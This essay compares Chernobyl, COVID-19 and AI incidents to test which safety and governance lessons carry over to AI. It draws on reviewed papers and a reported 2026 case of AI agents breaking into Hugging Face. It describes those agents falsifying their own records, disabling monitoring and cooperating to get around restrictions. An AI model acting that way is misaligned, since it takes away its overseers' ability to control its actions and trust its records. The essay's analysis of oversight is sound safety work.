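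The best evidence for the essay on those countries comes from *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024). They find an immediate and lasting slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl, driven by democracies. Public fear was only part of the explanation, because the industry's rivals also took advantage of the accident. In the United States, donations from fossil-fuel companies to members of Congress rose after the accident and became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it.

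Makarin and colleagues also found a harm that neither prediction included. Democracies built few new reactors, so they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and the old ones were more likely to have accidents. A backlash against a technology can therefore leave people with an older and more dangerous version of it.

Cost and accidents are difficult to separate as causes, because safety rules written after an accident can make later reactors more expensive. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* attributes part of the expense to stricter standards and part to a shortage of experienced builders, which itself results from building fewer reactors. But accidents did not make rising costs inevitable. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, points out that some countries avoided them, and that China's nuclear output has grown by almost 800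 percent in two decades, though from a very low base.

National politics also made a great difference. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and their government closed all the country's nuclear plants. Swedes had voted in 1980, after Three Mile Island, to phase out their nuclear plants by 2010, but their government still let new reactors start up. When fallout from Chernobyl landed on Sweden, the government came under immense public pressure to speed up the phase-out but did not.

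The essay is right that Chernobyl set nuclear power back, particularly in democracies. Its percentage for Three Mile Island is much less reliable, and neither percentage is a sound basis for predicting how an accident would affect AI.

### What followed COVID-19

If scale alone made governments act, a pandemic that killed at least 20 million people should have brought far stricter rules than Chernobyl did.

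Before the outbreak, the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, already required governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event might be an international emergency. Governments also had to send at least a first reply within 24 hours when the WHO asked about a report. In January 2020 the WHO waited two days for details from China and could do nothing about it.

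Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. A new committee helps countries comply but cannot punish those that don't. The World Health Organization (WHO) still needs a government's consent to send investigators. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and has since left the WHO.

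The WHO's member states adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025. Much of it concerns fairness. Participating drug companies would make a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO as they produced them, and donate at least half of that share. In return they would get access to samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. The assembly left the details of this exchange to an annex, which had to be adopted before the agreement could open for signature. The agreement also needs 60 ratifications to take effect and is not yet in force. The text expressly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccination or changes to national law.

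The American limits on research are narrower, but institutions that break them can lose federal research money for up to five years. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also suspended federal funding for such work in the United States until officials had written a new policy. They missed his 120-day deadline. The Washington Examiner column *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) describes another White House order, issued in July 2026, as a ban on funding gain-of-function research.

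A ban on federal funding does not cover work that companies or other governments pay for. A former senior health official from a Trump administration told Axios that the number of laboratories doing this kind of research had "gone up, not down" despite the political reaction (*A convergence of biological risks*).

### Making rules when the cause is disputed

When governments wrote the notification convention of 1986, they had a misleading account of the explosion because Soviet delegates had left out the fault in the control rods. This did not harm the convention, since a duty to report an accident is equally useful whether the operators or the designers were to blame. But engineers could not have corrected the rods without knowing what was wrong with them.

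The same distinction applies to the pandemic. The health regulations concern how quickly governments report an outbreak, so they do not depend on where the virus came from. The Pandemic Agreement also has sections on prevention, which would require governments to work on both reducing infections from animals and preventing accidental releases from laboratories. Governments can make such rules without knowing the cause, although not knowing makes it harder to decide where to spend most of the money.

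The American orders are more vulnerable to the dispute over COVID-19's origin. There is a good case for restricting the most dangerous experiments even if the chance that research caused the pandemic is small. But the White House presents a laboratory origin as fact, so people who reject that claim have a reason to distrust the restrictions too. The next president can also revoke an executive order without Congress's approval.

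### Whether smaller accidents are enough

Small accidents have sometimes changed the rules for dangerous research. The American funding pause of October 2014 came within months of the CDC's mistakes with anthrax and flu, in which nobody fell ill. Other small accidents have changed nothing, such as the valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977. The cases differ in who noticed and how they responded, not in the amount of harm. The CDC's mistakes became public, and the officials who funded the research could stop paying for it. At Davis-Besse, few people outside the industry noticed, and those inside it did not pass on the warning.

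The AI incidents of 2026 were widely publicised. Within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, the White House brought leading AI companies together to discuss models that could breach other systems' security. By the end of August, 1,370 employees of AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to lead efforts towards global safeguards. California sued OpenAI and passed a law on independent assessments, and OpenAI asked for tougher reporting rules.

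In the Washington Examiner column, Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, concedes that no Republican likes to take the lead on regulation. But he wants the law to require companies to report AI incidents, and he wants the president's order on cyber threats from AI to cover systems that companies use only internally. He opposes anything as drastic as the ban on gain-of-function funding, and he thinks a plan to pace American development would be futile unless China slowed down too.

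So the executive was too pessimistic about whether governments would respond to anything short of a catastrophe. He may still be right about the race, because nothing governments did in response to these incidents prevents one company from overtaking another that has stopped. The federal government also has no AI regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could impose new requirements on every American reactor after Three Mile Island. A larger disaster would add to the pressure to create one, but Chernobyl and COVID-19 give little reason to expect countries would then agree on limits they could enforce against each other.

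## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

Some differences between AI and older technologies weaken an argument from Chernobyl or Wuhan because AI lacks the mechanism that did the harm. Other differences leave the argument intact and suggest that an AI accident would be harder to manage. Critics of the analogies often list both kinds together, as if every difference were a reason to worry less.

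### Reactor, virus and AI system compared

| Feature | Reactor | Virus | AI system | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the hazard | Tested theory, though nobody had applied it to the RBMK at low power | Partial theory, but laboratories can test many questions directly | Developers can measure behaviour but often cannot explain it | Makes AI harder to manage |
| Source of growth | Neutrons, until the core breaks apart | Infection, until people become immune or keep apart | Copying, commercial demand and AI's help with AI research | Weakens forecasts of how fast an accident would spread |
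| Containment and copying | Walls can hold a release, and a reactor cannot multiply | Multiplies in its hosts | Anyone with the file can copy it, but needs computers to run it | Makes AI harder to manage |
| Detection from outside | Instruments abroad pick up radiation | Patients fall ill, and laboratories can read the genome | No physical trace, though victims may notice an attack | Makes AI harder to manage |
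| Action against its operators | None | Evolves but cannot plan | Agents can evade or disable monitoring | Weakens the analogy and makes AI harder to manage |
| Control | A state ministry | State institutes, universities and companies | Mostly private companies | Weakens arguments about political secrecy |

The first nuclear reactor shows how much understanding matters. Enrico Fermi's team built it in 1942 under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, without a containment building. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why this did not end badly. Fermi predicted in advance which movement of a control rod would start a lasting rise in radiation. The level then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, or 14 times:

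2¹⁴ = 16,384.

Fermi then shut the reactor down. Each generation of neutrons had been 0.06 percent larger than the last. If the increase had reached about 0.65 percent, prompt neutrons alone could have sustained the reaction, as they did at Chernobyl. According to the website, the outcome was due to Fermi's understanding, and inspectors and rulebooks would have been little help without it. The comparison makes AI look worse, in the website's account, because AI developers understand their systems far less well than Fermi understood his reactor. The website also acknowledges that Fermi might have missed something. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of lithium was inert, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they expected.

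Chernobyl only partly supports this view. Nobody had calculated the steam effect at low power, which was a failure of understanding. But specialists understood the fault in the control rods, while the operators did not. The IAEA's advisers thought an independent safety review would "surely" have exposed the design's defects, so better oversight might also have produced the missing knowledge.

The growth of an accident is harder to compare. A runaway reactor destroys itself within seconds, while a virus can keep spreading for months. Omicron, a later variant of the COVID-19 virus, reached one in four Americans and about half of all Europeans within 100 days of its discovery, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. AI has no single growth process. A stolen model spreads as people copy it, while the most capable models improve as companies add computing power and use AI in their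 own research. Chernobyl and the pandemic are therefore no guide to how quickly an AI accident would unfold, although early action is more effective than late action against anything that multiplies.

Copying a model could make an AI accident impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall a file once strangers have it. But large models need expensive computers, and several researchers have compared advanced chips to uranium as something governments could control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports two limits to that comparison. Chips are harder to find because they emit no radiation, and nothing in the nuclear field corresponds closely to the release of a trained model.

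The argument about secrecy is stronger for AI because AI accidents are harder to detect. Swedish instruments exposed the Chernobyl accident within three days, so Soviet officials could not keep it secret. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it in July 2026, but not whose it was. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's computers, outsiders might never have learned of the incident.

Nuclear safety procedures also assume that the machine is not trying to defeat its instruments. The data program at Unit 4 stopped three times in the last hour, but the reactor had not switched it off. OpenAI's agents experimented with false entries in their own records, and according to California's lawsuit, the company admitted that some could disable monitoring. Neither Chernobyl nor Wuhan offers a lesson for this problem. Investigators of AI accidents do have one advantage, because many agents write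 out their reasoning as they work.

### Organisations, pressure and races

Many of these differences matter less if the lesson is about people. An opinion article in the Greek newspaper *To Vima* accepts that AI systems do not fail like reactors, but warns that rapid growth could outpace the institutions meant to supervise them. Saarinen (2026) goes further in *Invisible Risk*, using Chernobyl to argue that catastrophic failure is "institutionally produced, not accidental".

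An organisation's failures lead to an accident only if there is a hazard it has failed to remove. In explaining Chernobyl, the IAEA's advisers gave the greatest weight to the reactor's physical characteristics. If the reactor had lost power as its water boiled, the same ministries and crew would probably have had an unsuccessful test instead of an explosion. The Carnegie Endowment warns against relying too heavily on Chernobyl even for lessons about nuclear safety, because RBMK reactors are not widely used.

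Writers who favour the organisational reading disagree about the role of competition. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside group Chernobyl with the Challenger shuttle disaster and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The space race had largely faded by the time Challenger was lost in 1986, and they argue that neither Soviet plant faced much competition. If disasters happen without a race, ending the AI race would not be enough to prevent them.

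In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues list Chernobyl as an example of a "permanent rush culture". They cite the Politburo's demand for faster construction of power stations and the delay of the fatal test so that nearby factories could meet their quotas. They call these end-of-quarter quotas, which looks like a mistake, since the delay came on 25 April, in the first month of a quarter. But the grid controller did ask for the delay. Lyman (2026), in *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, also includes the priority given to power production among the causes, though he puts excessive secrecy "above all".

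The two accounts are compatible, because the pressure on Soviet managers was domestic. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside are wrong only in describing Chernobyl as an accident "in the absence of external pressures". In their own account of Challenger, they mention a culture that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. Barkett and colleagues add that repeated delays had reversed the burden of proof at NASA, so engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

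Accidents can happen without a race, but that doesn't show that racing is harmless. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside agree, and devote a separate chapter to its dangers. Boeing's 737 MAX is a better example of them. After Airbus announced a new version of its competing airliner, Boeing modified an old design because this was faster and cheaper than starting again. To correct the modified plane's handling, it added software that relied on a single sensor, and two planes crashed. In one formal model in Hatz's review, safety work can even increase the risk in a technology race by encouraging competitors to release immature systems sooner.

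Slowing the race between AI companies would remove one source of pressure, but a company or government project with no rivals could still rush to meet its own deadlines.

### What the case comparisons support

Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters are rarely freak events, because people usually knew about the hazards and did not act. Chernobyl's control rods are a fairly good example. The paper is less reliable about the night of the accident. It says investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators, but the IAEA's advisers confirmed that the crew ran the reactor with too few rods inserted and that some pumps exceeded their flow limits.

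The paper also uses Chernobyl to show that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. The principle is sound, but Chernobyl is a poor example of it because the reactor's control rods, which could raise the power as they entered the core, were themselves unsafe.

Chernobyl is a much better example of Kroll and colleagues' point about blame. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. Nuclear Engineering International recounts how the Soviet account of 1986 put Chernobyl's operators in this position. Prosecutors did much the same when they charged the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018, although the automated system had also failed to recognise her. A hospital could similarly tell a nurse to check a chatbot's advice and then blame the nurse for missing an error.

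Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that let organisations drift towards disaster: pressure to produce, false confidence from earlier success, information that does not travel between departments, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. They call the information problem "structural secrecy", though it can occur without anyone concealing anything. Structural secrecy fits the case of the warning OpenAI missed in May 2026.

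Their evidence that AI companies are drifting in all four ways is weaker. Each of their historical cases mainly illustrates a different condition, and they chose the cases because investigators had documented them unusually well. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also acknowledge that evidence consistent with drift doesn't prove it. Resignations by safety researchers, for example, are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions.

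The missing comparison could change the conclusion a great deal. Suppose 1,000 organisations run hazardous technology and ten have disasters, all after ignoring warnings. Anyone who studied only those ten would find the pattern every time. If 490 of the others also ignored warnings without a disaster, the chance of disaster among organisations that ignore warnings is

10 / (10 + 490) = 2 percent.

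In this invented example, every disaster follows an ignored warning, so the warnings still matter. But an ignored warning at a company would be a poor reason to predict a catastrophe there.

Research on "high-reliability organisations" has the opposite bias, because it concentrates on successes. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that avoided accidents. Anyone in such an organisation can raise an alarm and halt operations, and staff circulate reports of near misses widely in case somebody outside the chain of command recognises the problem. These practices are sensible for an AI company, but a convincing test would compare similar organisations with and without them.

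Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish learning from drift. Researchers could collect every revision of AI companies' safety policies and compare the dates with those of safety findings and competitors' releases. Companies are probably learning if their standards change after new evidence of danger, but competition is the more likely explanation if they loosen standards after a rival's release. Researchers could do this with public documents, though companies might obscure the pattern by citing safety research to justify changes they wanted for commercial reasons.

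Kroll and colleagues are at their most useful on authority. In experiments, appointing someone to argue against a decision had limited effects when colleagues treated the objections as a formality. They prefer a commitment made in advance, such as the "error budget" that large internet companies use to limit service failures. If a company allows a service to be unavailable for 0.1 percent of a 30-day month, the budget is

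30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes.

Once failures at an internet company reach the agreed limit, its engineers can delay new features without arguing the case again. An AI company could set a similar limit on unauthorised actions by its agents. However, internet companies have a commercial reason to keep their services running. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulators or other outsiders will have to impose the limit.

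They also reject the idea that AI is too new for ordinary safety engineering, and regard talk of human extinction as speculation that distracts from present harms. Yudkowsky and Soares believe almost the opposite. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. Better communication inside OpenAI might have prevented it, but traditional safety engineering did not have to deal with hundreds of machines cooperating to get around their restrictions.

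### Objections to biological and nuclear comparisons

David Manheim, in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, objects to comparing AI with dangerous pathogens. His argument has three parts:

- **Targets.** A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and have evolved defences. AI could do harm through computers, courts, markets, political systems and much else, few of which anyone designed to withstand it.
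- **Protection.** Public health has large budgets, established treatments and a ban on biological weapons. Methods for limiting harm from AI are mostly untested.
- **Standards.** Doctors know which diseases to report and to whom. Laboratory workers also have a personal reason to follow safety rules, since they could be the first to fall ill. AI developers had no comparable reporting system when he wrote, and many opposed safeguards.

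California and China have since introduced reporting rules for some AI incidents, though the rules have large gaps. Manheim may also be too confident that decades of effort have greatly reduced laboratory accidents in biology, because no reliable worldwide count exists. But his point about personal danger is a good one, because an AI researcher who runs a careless experiment is unlikely to be its first victim.

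Readers replied that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists would not call their own field well understood. One commenter, Steve, objected to weighing similarities against differences at all. He said that he and Manheim were nearly identical for a lesson in anatomy but perhaps quite different in their taste in films. He thought it was meaningless to ask whether the two of them were alike "overall", and that the same was true of AI and biology.

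Manheim accepted that careful comparisons could work. He would say that COVID-19 showed the value of intervening early against exponential growth, but not that governments should regulate AI "the way biological pathogens are". He had already written that the differences were a reason for caution but not a sufficient reason to reject similar policies. By the end, he and Steve disagreed mostly about how carelessly other people use the analogy. Steve's rule is better because it requires checking whether a difference affects the particular inference.

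*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) proposes borrowing several practices from biological laboratories, including safety officers, training and graded levels of precaution. A safety officer could be useful at an AI company even though software cannot infect anyone. Graded levels are harder to transfer because they depend on knowing how dangerous something is before work with it begins, and an AI model's abilities may become clear only during or after training.

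Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is a general-purpose technology made largely by private companies, that it changes quickly and is hard to monitor, and that governments disagree about its dangers. These differences are strong reasons not to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can measure and track nuclear material.

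Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies are not very similar. It can supply concepts, as when researchers adapt ideas about nuclear deterrence to rivalry over AI. It can help people avoid repeating a failed policy, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Ambitious proposals from the past can also make present ones seem less outlandish.

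This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it sets a low standard. If an analogy is useful whether or not a policy transfers, it can hardly fail. Hatz also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Her review therefore cannot show how many researchers find the comparison worthwhile.

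Most of the works she covers concern weapons, treaties and strategy. Those on reactor safety are closer to the lessons of Chernobyl and more optimistic. They recommend three measures that could apply to AI even if AI models don't behave like reactors: outside inspectors with technical expertise, rules on who pays for a disaster, and agreement in advance about which events a company must report.

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that treating AI like a sudden nuclear war encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, in which damage spreads through connected global systems in uncertain ways. That comparison may suit disinformation or economic disruption, but it is little help in understanding a particular accident at one company.

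### Arms races and safety thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some AI safety organisations cite an arms race with China to justify abandoning safety limits from the nuclear age. They call this "safety revisionism". They say that terms such as "safety case", which engineers use for a structured argument backed by evidence, have acquired weaker meanings in AI.

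Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that the annual risk of death from nuclear power should never exceed one in 10,000 per person, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. In a country of 100 million people, these figures correspond to

100,000,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 10,000 deaths a year at the upper limit, and

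100,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 1 death a year at the target.

(The passage from Starr that Khlaaf and West quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, but one in 100 million is 0.01 per million.) Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risk and let the public and its representatives decide how much to accept. He developed these ideas during the Cold War, which is good evidence that a country can compete with a dangerous rival and still set limits.

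The charge does not apply to everyone who compares AI with nuclear technology or worries about a race. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside want companies to show that their plans are safe before training begins. Hatz's review includes a proposal that developers prove that certain risks fall below thresholds set in advance, which is close to what Khlaaf and West want. Khlaaf and West also claim that AI is a decision aid or a form of automation, not a weapon itself. That claim looks less reassuring after agents broke into another company's systems without being told to.

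Their remedy would also be hard to apply to AI. A legislature can decide that one death in 100 million people is acceptable, but nobody knows how to show that an advanced AI model meets such a standard. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often valves and pumps fail, though Kroll and colleagues warn that even those calculations can give a false sense of control. A threshold would still make clear who had decided how much risk the public should bear, and regulators could require more caution when a company could not estimate the risk.

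### Testing one lesson inside an AI company

The most promising lesson from Chernobyl is that the people running a system must be told about its known faults in a way that lets them act. The Soviet designers' letter about the control rods did not do this. The lesson does not depend on graphite reactors, communism or a competitive race, so researchers could test it with evidence from an AI company.

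For each serious incident, investigators would need a dated record of who first noticed the fault, whom they told, what the message said, who replied and what changed. Kroll and colleagues call this kind of record-keeping "traceability" and note that software companies often record changes to code better than the reasons for them. The records could still support several explanations of an incident.

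| Finding | What it would mean for the lesson |
|---|---|
| One team knew of the fault, but the staff running the system did not | Confirms it |
| Staff received a warning that did not explain the danger | Confirms it, and shows that sending a message is not enough |
| Staff understood the danger but managers told them to continue | Counts against it, because they lacked authority rather than information |
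| Nobody knew of the fault | Counts against it, because the company needed better research or testing |
| An AI agent hid or altered the evidence | Shows a problem that the Chernobyl lesson does not cover |

The proportions would matter more than any single case. Suppose investigators examined 80 of OpenAI's losses of control during testing and found that 32 followed warnings that had not reached the right people or had not explained the danger. Better communication could then have prevented at most

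32 / 80 = 40 percent.

If the real figure were 5 percent, the lesson would be true of Chernobyl but of little use to that company. Investigators should also examine warnings that staff acted on, since a list of accidents leaves out the ones that warnings prevented.

A stronger test would compare incidents before and after a company improved its system for passing on warnings. If the new system works, known faults should cause fewer incidents per test, while the rate of incidents from unknown faults should change much less. If both rates fell equally, something else, such as safer models or tighter restrictions, would probably explain the improvement.

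A company can test how it handles fault reports before an accident happens. Kroll and colleagues recommend that staff rehearse failures, and some software engineers deliberately introduce faults to see how their systems respond. An AI company could send a realistic fault report from one team without telling the others it was a drill, then measure how long the report took to reach the person able to stop the affected system, and whether that person stopped it. Repeated delays would show that the company had the same weakness as the Soviet plants. Prompt action in a drill would be less conclusive, because a company loses far less by stopping a test than by stopping the training of its most important model.
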